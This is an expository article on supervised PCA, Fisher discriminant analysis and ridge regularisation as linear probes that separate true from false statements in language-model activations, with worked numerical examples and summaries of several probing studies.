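# Supervised principal component analysis as a probe of model activations

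## Activations, probes and the spread of data within and between classes

Supervised principal component analysis (supervised PCA) reduces data with many coordinates to a few, using class labels to help choose which directions to keep. Ordinary PCA chooses them without labels. Several methods with different formulas share the name "supervised PCA", so two papers that use it may describe different procedures. In work on language models, the name refers to a probe, which is a small classifier. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trained it on the activations (internal numbers) of sixteen models to tell true statements from false ones.

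A language model converts a true sentence such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", or a false counterpart such as "The city of Riga is in Estonia", into vectors of numbers before it predicts what comes next. Given many such sentences, a researcher can ask whether the vectors for the true ones differ from the vectors for the false ones, and along which directions. The gap between the classes has to be compared with the ordinary variation within them, because two finite samples almost always have somewhat different averages.

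### Activations and the choice of token

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of d numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Some papers call it an embedding or a hidden state. A statement of L tokens yields an L × d array at every layer, and d is typically a few thousand in models with several billion parameters. Most probes use the activation of one token at one layer, so the researcher has to choose both. Researchers commonly choose a middle layer. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), the accuracy of true/false probes peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset.

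Researchers usually use the activation at the last token, which is often the full stop. In these models, an activation can depend only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole sentence. At "Riga", for example, the country has not yet appeared.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested this by copying activations between two runs of the same model. One run had a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, followed by "This statement is:". The other had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which made the claim true. Marks and Tegmark copied one activation at a time from the true run into the false one and measured how far the model's preference moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of positions mattered: the city name, the end of the statement together with its full stop, and the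 end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The second group is the natural place to look for a summary of the statement, and they took their activations from there. The largest model they studied, with 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad consider relying on the last token one of the field's flawed assumptions. A signal that arises at "Latvia" may not survive intact to the end of the text. In one of their examples, a probe correctly scored a statement as false at its full stop, giving it 0.39 on a scale where 1 means true. The text then continued, and at its closing question mark the score was 0.95. Using only the last token is convenient and works best on short sentences that end where the claim ends.

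### What a linear probe computes

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a frozen model, one whose own parameters do not change. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the d numbers in an activation z and adds a constant:

g(z) = w·z + b

The weight vector w is a direction in activation space. Moving z along w raises the score, and moving it at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. The points with g(z) = 0 form a flat boundary, with one predicted class on each side.

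A flat boundary often separates the classes for simple statements, though this is not guaranteed in advance. Studies have repeatedly found linear subspaces that separate true from false statements, and *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one account of how they could arise. In this account, true statements tend to occur near other true statements in the training data, so a model that separates true from false can predict later tokens better. The evidence comes mainly from a one-layer toy model. Probes can also be non-linear, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses a network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. The added flexibility does not always help. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, the non-linear probes did worse than the best linear ones.

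Logistic regression is a standard way to find w and b. It converts the score into a probability that the statement is true, p = σ(w·z + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Training minimises the average loss, where the loss on each example is −log(probability given to the correct label). The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the average most. If some flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the average loss keeps falling as w grows longer and never reaches a minimum. Adding a penalty on the length of w prevents this. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which probes the last token for whether a sentence is grammatical, adds α‖w‖² to the average loss and chooses α by trying values on separate development data.

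### Why accuracy needs held-out examples

When d is in the thousands, success on the training examples is nearly useless as evidence. If n is no larger than d, then for any assignment of labels, even a random one, some linear probe fits it perfectly, unless the points are specially arranged. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, of negated statements about Spanish words, has 354 rows, so a linear probe on activations with several thousand coordinates could classify every row correctly whatever the labels meant.

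Researchers therefore set some examples aside and measure accuracy on those. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the other 20%, while *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a 70/30 split. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* uses six-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into six parts and tests on each part a probe trained on the other five.

A random split can still leak information from the training set into the test set. Suppose "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is in the training set and "The city of Riga is not in Latvia" is in the test set. The probe has already been trained on the pairing of Riga with Latvia, which may contribute to a good score. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divide their data roughly 55/20/25 into training, calibration and test sets and keep each pairing of subject and object within one set, so a statement and its negation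 stay together. The test sentences still share a template with the training sentences. Held-out accuracy therefore shows that the classes differ in a repeatable way on such sentences, but not whether the difference comes from truth or from something that accompanies it.

### Principal component analysis

Training a probe on all d coordinates requires estimating d weights. One can instead reduce the activations to k coordinates and train the classifier on those. PCA is the oldest and most common tool for this reduction.

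It works from the covariance matrix. Write z₁, …, zₙ for the activations and μ for their mean. The total covariance is the d × d matrix

Σ_t = (1/n) ∑ᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ_t holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of coordinates. The variance along any direction, given by a unit vector u, is the variance of the projections uᵀz, which equals uᵀΣ_t u. Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley (2019) derive this result, up to the factor 1/n, at the start of their tutorial *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis*.

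An eigenvector of Σ_t is a direction v that the matrix only rescales, so Σ_t v = νv, where the number ν is its eigenvalue. If v has length one, the variance along it is ν. A covariance matrix has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length one, and any unit vector can be written as u = a₁v₁ + … + a_d v_d, with squared coefficients that add up to one. The variance along u is a₁²ν₁ + … + a_d²ν_d, a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so no direction has more variance than the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. PCA keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, note that among all linear maps to k dimensions, projecting onto these eigenvectors preserves the most variance and gives the smallest reconstruction error.

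This calculation does not use the labels. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with equal numbers of true statements centred on (0, 1) and false ones centred on (0, −1). Within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variance 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The second axis separates the classes almost perfectly, because the centres lie 2 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 0.1. But its total variance is only 1.01, so PCA with k = 1 keeps the first axis, along which the classes have the same mean and spread.

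Real activations show both outcomes. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the top two principal components of activations over the full stop, true and false statements separated clearly in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B. They had built those datasets to vary little except in truth, which favours PCA. When they used activations over the final word instead, the top components sometimes tracked the word itself, and sentences ending in "China" formed one cluster whether true or false. In the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". Marks and Tegmark limited these statements to numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine because, when the numbers started from one, their size dominated the leading components.

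Whitening, which often accompanies PCA, changes the coordinates so that each has variance one and no two are correlated. One version multiplies every activation by W = Σ_t^(−1/2), which makes the covariance WΣ_tW the identity matrix. Another expresses the data along the eigenvectors and divides each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, which gives the same result up to a rotation. Every direction in whitened data has the same variance, so high-variance directions no longer dominate low-variance ones. In the two-coordinate example, whitening would shrink the first axis tenfold and leave the second almost unchanged. If PCA has already discarded the second axis, however, whitening cannot recover it.

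### Spread within classes and between them

To see what PCA is adding together, bring in the labels. For each example i, let mᵢ be the mean of the class that contains it. Three matrices, known as scatter matrices, measure three kinds of spread:

S_t = ∑ᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ, the total scatter, around the overall mean;

S_w = ∑ᵢ (zᵢ − mᵢ)(zᵢ − mᵢ)ᵀ, the within-class scatter, of examples around their own class mean;

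S_b = ∑ᵢ (mᵢ − μ)(mᵢ − μ)ᵀ, the between-class scatter, of the class means around the overall mean.

These matrices satisfy S_t = S_w + S_b. Each deviation can be written as zᵢ − μ = (zᵢ − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − μ), and multiplying out the product in S_t gives S_w, S_b and two cross terms, ∑ᵢ (zᵢ − mᵢ)(mᵢ − μ)ᵀ and its transpose. Within each class, mᵢ − μ is constant and the deviations zᵢ − mᵢ sum to zero because mᵢ is the class mean, so both cross terms are zero.

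A example with four points on a line shows that the total scatter is the sum of the within-class and between-class scatter. One class contains 1 and 3, and the other contains 7 and 9. The class means are 2 and 8, and the overall mean is 5. The squared distances from the overall mean give a total scatter of 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 40. Each point is 1 from its class mean, so the within-class scatter is 4. Each class mean is 3 from the overall mean, and there are four points, so the between-class scatter is 4 × 9 = 36.

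Dividing all three matrices by n gives the covariances, with Σ_t = Σ_w + Σ_b. In the example, this is 10 = 1 + 9. The identity depends on consistent conventions, and published definitions vary. *lfda* (2016), a paper on an R package for discriminant analysis, weights each class mean by the number of examples in its class, which agrees with the sum over examples above. Ghojogh and colleagues also give an unweighted version, which would make the between-class scatter 18 here and break the equality. Another common convention divides the within-class scatter by n − 2, to allow for the two estimated means, and the between-class scatter by n. With four points, the sum is then 2 + 9 = 11 instead of 10. With 3,000 examples, dividing by n − 2 makes the within-class part less than 0.1% too large.

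With two classes Σ_b has a very simple form. Let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of true and false statements, μ₊ and μ₋ their means, and δ = μ₊ − μ₋ the mean difference. The overall mean lies on the line between the class means, so μ₊ − μ = (n₋/n)δ and μ₋ − μ = −(n₊/n)δ. Substituting these into the definition gives

Σ_b = (n₊n₋/n²) δδᵀ

which for classes of equal size is δδᵀ/4. In the four-point example δ is 6, and 36/4 = 9 as before. The matrix δδᵀ sends any vector v to δ(δᵀv), a multiple of δ, so as long as the class means differ Σ_b has rank one: all the variance between two class means lies along a single line. With C classes the rank is at most C − 1, since, as *On the Spectral Structure and Objective Equivalence of Orthogonal Multilabel Fisher Discriminants* (2026) explains, the deviations of the class means, weighted by class size, sum to zero. Adding a third class of statements, neither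 true nor false, would allow at most one further dimension.

The variance along any unit vector u splits in the same way: uᵀΣ_t u = uᵀΣ_w u + uᵀΣ_b u. In the two-coordinate example, the first axis has a variance of 100 within classes and 0 between them, and the second has 0.01 within and 1 between. PCA keeps the first axis because its total variance is larger, 100 against 1.01. The Fisher criterion divides the between-class variance by the within-class variance, which gives 0 for the first axis and 100 for the second.

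## The Fisher criterion and the directions it selects

A probe can use any direction in activation space, not only the coordinate axes. With thousands of coordinates, nobody can compare directions one by one, so researchers need a formula for the best one. For a weight vector w, the Fisher criterion is

J(w) = wᵀΣ_b w / wᵀΣ_w w

The name comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, had four measurements (the length and width of sepals and petals) for 50 flowers from each of three iris species. As Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, recounts, he looked for the weighted sum of the four that made the gap between species means largest relative to the standard deviation within species. Call that gap, measured in within-class standard deviations, the separation D:

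D(w) = |wᵀδ| / √(wᵀΣ_w w)

For two classes, J = (n₊n₋/n²)D², or D²/4 if the classes are equally large, so the same direction maximises both. Fisher (1938), in *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, described the result as the linear function that best discriminates between chosen classes. Some data need a non-linear function to separate the classes.

### Finding the maximum

Doubling w multiplies the numerator and the denominator of J by four, so J depends on the direction of w and not on its length. At a maximum, the gradient of J is zero. By the quotient rule, the gradient is

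∇J = 2(Σ_b w − J(w) Σ_w w) / wᵀΣ_w w

so the best w must satisfy

Σ_b w = J Σ_w w

The equation Σ_b w = J Σ_w w is a generalised eigenvalue problem, because its right-hand side has Σ_w w where an ordinary eigenvalue problem has only w. If Σ_w is invertible, multiplying both sides by its inverse gives the ordinary problem Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b w = J w. The solutions are then the eigenvectors of Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b, and each eigenvalue is the value of J along its eigenvector. Σ_w is not invertible when there are too few examples.

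A zero gradient could also mark a minimum or a saddle point. A change of coordinates shows that the largest eigenvalue really is the maximum. Put v = Σ_w^(1/2) w, which turns the criterion into

J = vᵀAv / vᵀv, where A = Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2)

The matrix A is symmetric, so the argument used for PCA applies. J is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of A, so it cannot exceed the largest. A has the same eigenvalues as Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b. The change of coordinates whitens the data with the within-class covariance, which makes the variation within classes equal in every direction. The method then finds the direction along which the class means vary most.

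### The solution for two classes

For two classes, no eigenvalue routine is necessary. Since Σ_b = (n₊n₋/n²)δδᵀ, the vector Σ_b w is always a multiple of δ. The equation Σ_b w = J Σ_w w then makes Σ_w w a multiple of δ too, provided J is not zero, and so

w ∝ Σ_w⁻¹δ

The Fisher direction, Σ_w⁻¹δ, gives the criterion its largest possible value, J = (n₊n₋/n²) δᵀΣ_w⁻¹δ. When Σ_w is a multiple of the identity matrix, the spread within classes is equal in every direction, and the Fisher direction is the direction of the mean difference δ. Otherwise the two directions usually differ.

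Suppose there are equal numbers of true and false statements, with

Σ_w = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and δ = (4, 0)

The class means differ by 4 on the first coordinate and are equal on the second. The inverse of Σ_w is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], so Σ_w⁻¹δ = (4, −4). This is the direction (1, −1), so the probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first. Along this direction the class means are 4 apart and the within-class variance is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so the separation is 4 standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the means is 2 standard deviations from each. If the classes are Gaussian, 97.7% of each class lies on the correct side.

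The table compares this direction with the mean difference and the first principal component of the same data. Each direction has a first weight of 1, so the gap between the class means is 4 in every row.

| Direction | Within-class standard deviation | Separation D | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher direction, (1, −1) | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 97.7% |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 92.1% |
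| First principal component, (1, 0.19) | 1.56 | 2.57 | 1.65 | 90.1% |

Projecting on the mean difference produces about three and a half times as many errors as projecting on the Fisher direction. The first principal component produces slightly more errors than the mean difference, because it adds some of the second coordinate where the Fisher direction subtracts it. Separation may matter for more than classification. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that adding a direction to a model's activations changed its behaviour more reliably when the two classes were better separated along that direction.

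### Why a coordinate with equal means gets weight

On its own, the second coordinate is useless for telling the classes apart. It helps because it carries noise that also affects the first coordinate. One way to produce exactly the covariance above is to let a and b be independent noise terms with variance 1 and set

z₁ = ±2 + a + b and z₂ = a

where the sign is plus for true statements and minus for false ones. Subtracting z₂ from z₁ leaves ±2 + b. The class difference is intact and half of the noise variance is gone. The term a could be sentence length, for instance, if longer sentences raised both coordinates and were equally common among true and false statements.

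A large weight in a probe is therefore not evidence that the classes differ on that coordinate. Conversely, a researcher who first discards every coordinate with similar class means would lose z₂ here, along with the gain from 92.1% to 97.7%.

The gain depends on the correlation between z₁ and z₂ staying the same in new data. Suppose that in another set of statements the class means are unchanged but the covariance between the coordinates is −1 instead of 1. Along (1, −1) the within-class variance is now 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, the separation falls to 1.79, and the accuracy falls to 81.4%. The mean difference does not use the second coordinate, so its accuracy stays at 92.1%. The Fisher direction is better on data like the training data, but it can lose more accuracy than the mean difference when the within-class covariance changes.

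### Using the total covariance in the denominator

Some descriptions of the method divide by the total variance instead of the within-class variance. The direction is the same. Since Σ_t = Σ_w + Σ_b, the new ratio is

wᵀΣ_b w / wᵀΣ_t w = wᵀΣ_b w / (wᵀΣ_w w + wᵀΣ_b w) = J / (1 + J)

The new ratio increases whenever J increases, so both ratios rank directions in the same order. It is easier to interpret because it lies between 0 and 1 and equals the share of the variance along w that comes from the difference between classes. In the worked example, it is 4/5 for the Fisher direction and 2/3 for the mean difference.

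The formula for two classes gives the same direction. Here Σ_b = δδᵀ/4 = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and Σ_t = [[6, 1], [1, 1]], so Σ_t⁻¹δ = (0.8, −0.8), which is proportional to (1, −1). Dividing one covariance by n and the other by n − 2 does not change the direction either, because the matrix in the denominator becomes cΣ_w + Σ_b for some constant c close to 1, and the ratio J/(c + J) still increases with J.

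Computing Σ_t requires no labels, so for two classes the labels affect the Fisher direction only through δ. A researcher could also estimate Σ_t from unlabelled statements, provided they come from the same mixture of true and false. The Fisher criterion can be written with total variance in its denominator, so large total variance lowers a direction's score, whereas PCA looks for directions with large total variance.

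### Why C classes give at most C − 1 directions

With more than two classes, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the best single direction. The next gives the best direction among those whose scores are uncorrelated, within classes, with the scores along the first, and so on. At most C − 1 directions are useful, because Σ_b has rank at most C − 1. Mardia notes that with p measurements, the number of non-zero eigenvalues is the smaller of p and C − 1, if the class means are otherwise unrestricted. The class means coincide along every remaining eigenvector, so J is zero there.

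True and false statements therefore give one direction, and a "neither" class adds at most one more. A method that keeps ten directions for two classes has to choose nine by some other rule, because the Fisher criterion is zero for all nine.

Three classes also need only one direction if their means lie on a line. This would happen if the mean for "neither" statements were halfway between the means for true and false ones. An early example is Fisher's 1936 work on irises. His method separated two classes, and he dealt with the third species through a genetic hypothesis that placed the mean of *Iris versicolor* on the line between the other two, twice as far from *setosa* as from *virginica*. The average petal lengths of *setosa* and *virginica* are 1.46 and 5.55 cm, so the hypothesis predicts 4.19 cm for *versicolor*, and the actual average is 4.26 cm. The fit is worse for sepal width, where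 the prediction is 3.13 cm and the average is 2.77 cm.

Fisher extended the method to more than two classes in 1938, but Mardia describes this extension as incomplete and says that Fisher completed it in papers of 1939 and 1940. In 1948 C. R. Rao, a former doctoral student of Fisher's, generalised the analysis to a subspace that contains all the differences between several class means. Mardia credits a 1951 paper by Bryan with the practical solution, which uses the eigenvectors of Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b.

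On the iris data, the second direction adds little. With all four measurements, Mardia assigned each flower to the species with the nearest mean along the first direction alone and misclassified 2 of 150. With just sepal length and width, the first direction classified 117 flowers correctly, while a rule that uses both directions and assumes Gaussian classes with equal covariance classified 120 correctly. Mardia tested the rules on the same flowers he used to fit them, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

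### When the Fisher direction is optimal

Deriving the Fisher direction requires only means and covariances. Mardia points out that Fisher set up the problem without assuming any distribution and brought in normality to calculate the error rate. A stronger result holds if both classes are Gaussian and have the same covariance matrix Σ_w. The best possible classifier then compares the two probability densities at z, and the logarithm of their ratio is

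log[p(z | true) / p(z | false)] = wᵀz − ½wᵀ(μ₊ + μ₋), where w = Σ_w⁻¹δ

Because the covariances are equal, both log densities contain the same quadratic term, −½zᵀΣ_w⁻¹z. It cancels when one log density is subtracted from the other, leaving a linear function. If one class is more common, the log ratio of their frequencies shifts the threshold but not the direction. No classifier, linear or non-linear, can then have higher expected accuracy than a threshold on the score along the Fisher direction. With equally common classes, that accuracy is Φ(D/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the worked example, D = 4, so the accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7%.

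The same formula connects the Fisher direction with logistic regression. If the classes are equally common, applying σ to the log ratio gives the probability that a statement is true, which has exactly the form that logistic regression fits. Under these assumptions, the two methods approach the same direction as the number of examples grows. On other data they can differ, because examples near the boundary affect w in logistic regression more than those far from it, whereas the Fisher direction depends on all examples through their means and covariances.

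Mardia tested the normality assumption on the iris data with measures of skewness and kurtosis (how heavy the tails of a distribution are). Four Gaussian measurements would give a kurtosis of 24. The three species had values of 26.5, 22.9 and 24.3, none significantly different from 24 at the 5% level. This supports normality but does not test whether the species have equal covariances. More flexible classifiers gained little on the two sepal measurements. A kernel classifier, which estimates each species' density by smoothing over its flowers, got 127 of 150 right, and a classification tree got 119. The scores come from the training flowers, which favours the flexible methods.

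### Where the criterion fails

If the classes have unequal covariances, the quadratic terms no longer cancel and the best boundary is curved. Suppose that on one coordinate false statements have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, true statements have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and both classes are Gaussian and equally common. A threshold halfway between the means classifies 88.7% of statements correctly. Moving the threshold to 1.25 raises accuracy to 94.4%, and classifying only scores between 1.25 and 1.78 as true raises it to 96.2%. With several coordinates, the direction can be wrong as well as the threshold, because Σ_w averages the two class covariances in proportion to class size and the best flat boundary may need a different weighting.

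Several clusters within a class can cause a worse failure. Suppose the first coordinate is +1 if the city and country in a statement match and −1 if they do not, and the second is +1 if the statement lacks the word "not" and −1 if it contains it. "Riga is in Latvia" is at (1, 1) and "Riga is not in Estonia" is at (−1, −1), and both are true. The false statements are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the four groups are equally large, both classes have mean (0, 0), so δ is zero and J is zero in every direction. The product of the two coordinates is still +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, but the best flat boundary isolates one corner and classifies only 75% of the statements correctly.

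Clusters can be harmless. If statements about cities and statements about animals form separate clusters, and the gap between true and false is the same in both, the distance between the topics is part of Σ_w. The Fisher direction then tends to avoid the topic direction, much as it cancels the shared noise in the worked example. The "China" cluster that Marks and Tegmark saw in the top principal components is the kind of variation that the criterion can discount. Clusters cause problems when their arrangement differs between the classes.

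Classes can also have the same mean and differ only in spread. If two equally common Gaussian classes both have mean 0 but have standard deviations of 1 and 10, J is zero. Yet assigning every point within 2.16 of zero to the narrow class is right 89.9% of the time, and a linear probe with a single threshold at 2.16 is right 70% of the time. A J of zero therefore shows only that the class means are equal, and the classes may still be distinguishable, even by a linear probe.

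### Periodic number representations that a probe cannot read

A probe can also separate classes poorly even when their means differ greatly. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this in language models' representations of the numbers 0 to 999. It tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder after division by T from the number's token embedding, the vector a model assigns to the token before its first layer. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit, so the probe has ten classes.

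Other researchers had found that these vectors contain periodic patterns. A Fourier transform along the sequence of numbers measures how strongly the coordinates repeat at each period, and in many models it shows spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Such spikes seem to suggest that a model has learned something about last digits. Fu and colleagues proved what they imply about the classes. If Φ_T is the total power at period T and its harmonics, and N is the number of vectors, then

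trace(Σ_b) = Φ_T / N

The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the total between-class variance over all coordinates. The identity makes sense because averaging the vectors of all numbers that end in 7 leaves only what repeats every ten numbers. A spike therefore guarantees that the class means differ, but it gives no information about the within-class covariance.

Their lemma relates this to the Fisher criterion. Write J_max for the largest eigenvalue of Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b, and λ_min and λ_max for the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ_w. Then

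trace(Σ_b) / ((T − 1) λ_max) ≤ J_max ≤ trace(Σ_b) / λ_min

The upper bound holds because the between-class variance along a unit vector is at most trace(Σ_b), and the within-class variance is at least λ_min. The lower bound holds because Σ_b has at most T − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, so its largest is at least trace(Σ_b)/(T − 1), and the within-class variance along the corresponding eigenvector is at most λ_max. The upper bound is (T − 1)λ_max/λ_min times the lower bound, where λ_max/λ_min is the condition number of Σ_w.

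In the worked example, T − 1 is 1, trace(Σ_b) is 4, and the eigenvalues of Σ_w are 2.62 and 0.38. The lemma therefore bounds J_max between 1.53 and 10.47, and the true value is 4. If δ had the same length, J_max would equal the lower bound if δ pointed along the direction with the most within-class variance, and the upper bound if it pointed along the direction with the least.

Fu and colleagues also constructed vectors with arbitrarily strong periodic power that a linear probe cannot read. Each vector has one coordinate:

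e(n) = A × (remainder of n after division by T) + B × (whole part of n/T)

The between-class variance depends only on A, and the within-class variance depends only on B. With T = 10, N = 1,000 and A = 5, the between-class variance is 206. If B = 0.03, the within-class variance is 0.75, J is 275, and the ten classes form separate groups along the line. If B = 50, the between-class variance and the periodic power are unchanged, but J is about 0.0001. Sorted by value, the classes then run from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals, each with one predicted class, so it can classify at most 10.9% of the numbers correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

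They then trained models of roughly 230 to 320 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text and compared their number vectors. The models included a transformer, the usual design for current language models, and an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. Fu and colleagues reported probe accuracy as Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect classification. Probes of the transformer's vectors classified last digits with a κ of 85, or about 87% accuracy. The LSTM's vectors had more power at period 10, yet their probes stayed at chance. The LSTM's J_max was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

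Changing the training data could also remove the readable structure without removing the spikes. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurs, the transformer's vectors still had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, but the probes performed no better than chance. Number frequencies in ordinary text are periodic, which is enough to produce the spikes.

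*Convergent Evolution* also states in its theorem that when Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can perform above chance. The proof supports this only for probes that rely on a difference in means, because a single threshold can beat chance when classes have equal means but unequal spread. Fu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to the high condition number of Σ_w, but J_max does not have to be small when the condition number is high, because it also depends on how the class means align with the within-class variation. The measured J_max is more direct evidence, though with 1,000 numbers and 1,024 coordinates Σ_w is singular, so the lemma applies only after a projection to fewer dimensions.

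In a further experiment that fits their explanation, Fu and colleagues gave the LSTM residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The condition number fell from 8,569 to 1,048, and κ rose from chance to 85 for distinguishing odd from even numbers and to 39 for last digits. Residual connections change much else in a network, so the experiment does not isolate the condition number as the cause.

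## The ridge term and the problem of too few examples

The Fisher direction Σ_w⁻¹δ exists only if the within-class covariance Σ_w has an inverse. In the two-coordinate examples, Σ_w was a known 2 × 2 matrix. With real activations, a researcher has to estimate Σ_w, now a d × d matrix, from n examples, and if n is too small the estimate has no inverse. Adding a ridge term λI, a positive constant on the diagonal, makes the estimate invertible. The size of λ affects the resulting direction.

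### Why the estimated covariance has no inverse

The estimate of Σ_w is an average of n matrices (zᵢ − mᵢ)(zᵢ − mᵢ)ᵀ, each of rank one, so its rank is at most n. Within each class the deviations zᵢ − mᵢ sum to zero, so the last one is a linear combination of the others and adds nothing to the rank. With two classes the rank is therefore at most n − 2. If d > n − 2, at least d − (n − 2) eigenvalues of Σ_w are zero.

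The City Locations dataset of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad contains 7,252 statements, of which 2,768 are true, 2,732 are false and the rest belong to a "neither" class. They put 3,999 of the statements into the training set. If each class was split in the same proportion, about 3,030 of the training statements are true or false. An activation in Llama-3-8B, one of their sixteen models, has 4,096 coordinates. The rank of Σ_w is then at most 3,028, and the training activations have no within-class variation in at least 1,068 perpendicular directions. By the same calculation, their datasets on medicines and word definitions provide about 3,290 and 2,770 true or false training statements, which are also too few for Σ_w to have full rank.

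Collecting more examples removes the zero eigenvalues but leaves some that are far too small. Suppose the true Σ_w is the identity matrix, so that every direction has variance 1, and n is twice d. For large d, the estimated eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.91, by the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory. Multiplying δ by the inverse of this estimate would scale some of its components over 30 times as much as others, when all should be scaled equally.

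### Data piling

Take a unit vector w with Σ_w w = 0. The within-class variance along it is

wᵀΣ_w w = (1/n) ∑ᵢ (wᵀ(zᵢ − mᵢ))² = 0

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so each training example has the same score as its class mean. If wᵀδ is not zero, all the true statements have one score and all the false ones have another, so the Fisher criterion is infinite.

Statisticians call this data piling. Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, note that infinitely many directions have this property and single out the one that puts the two points farthest apart, the maximal data piling direction. Chang, Ahn and Jung (2021) define it as the unit vector w that maximises (wᵀδ)² subject to wᵀΣ_w w = 0. Let P be the projection onto the null space of Σ_w, the set of vectors that Σ_w sends to zero. For any unit vector w in the null space, wᵀδ =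 wᵀPδ, which is largest when w points along Pδ. The maximal data piling direction is therefore Pδ rescaled to length one, and the two points are ‖Pδ‖ apart.

An infinite criterion on the training data is not evidence that activations carry the label, because with this many dimensions, shuffled labels would almost always produce one too. Piling does not show that a direction is useless, either. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) studies benign overfitting, in which a classifier fits its training data perfectly and still does well on new data. It considers the case where the dimension grows while the number of examples stays fixed.

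A calculation with the dimensions of the City Locations case illustrates how much piling can reduce accuracy. Let both classes be Gaussian with Σ_w = I and means 4 apart, with d = 4,096 and 3,030 training examples, half in each class. The best possible direction is the true δ, which is 97.7% accurate. The null space of the estimated Σ_w contains 1,068 of the 4,096 dimensions and is randomly oriented, so it captures only about 26% of the squared length of δ. The estimated mean difference also contains sampling noise. On new data, the maximal piling direction is about 81% accurate, and the estimated mean difference is about 96% accurate.

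### The path from piling to the mean difference

The ridge term prevents an infinite criterion by adding λ‖w‖² to the denominator:

J_λ(w) = wᵀΣ_b w / (wᵀΣ_w w + λwᵀw)

This is the ordinary criterion with Σ_w + λI in place of Σ_w, so the earlier derivation gives the maximum at

w_λ = (Σ_w + λI)⁻¹δ

The effect is the same as adding independent noise of variance λ to every coordinate, which leaves no direction without within-class variance.

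The eigenvectors of Σ_w show what happens to each part of δ. Let v_j be these eigenvectors, with eigenvalues ν_j, and write δ = ∑ⱼ cⱼvⱼ, where cⱼ = vⱼᵀδ. Since (Σ_w + λI)vⱼ = (νⱼ + λ)vⱼ, the inverse divides each component by νⱼ + λ:

w_λ = ∑ⱼ [cⱼ / (νⱼ + λ)] vⱼ

The ridge term divides each component of the mean difference δ by its within-class variance plus λ. This changes little where the variance is much larger than λ, but where it is much smaller, the divisor is close to λ regardless of the estimated variance. For example, if two components of δ are equal in size and have variances 1 and 0.001, the Fisher direction without the ridge gives the second 1,000 times the weight of the first. Setting λ = 0.1 reduces that factor to about 11.

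As λ grows, every divisor approaches λ, so λw_λ approaches δ and the direction becomes that of the mean difference. As λ goes to zero, the outcome depends on whether Σ_w is singular. If it has an inverse, w_λ approaches the Fisher direction. If it is singular, the components with νⱼ = 0 have weight cⱼ/λ, which grows without limit while the other weights stay bounded. After multiplication by λ, only those components remain, and their sum is Pδ. The limit is the maximal piling direction, provided Pδ is not zero. (In the sPCA probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, λ has a different role, because that probe takes eigenvectors of a sum of matrices, and adding λI does not change them.)

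For the earlier example with Σ_w = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and δ = (4, 0), the direction is proportional to (1 + λ, −1). With λ = 1 this is (2, −1), which gives a separation of 3.58 and an accuracy of 96.3%. The last column of the table is for the earlier case where the covariance between the coordinates changes to −1 in new data.

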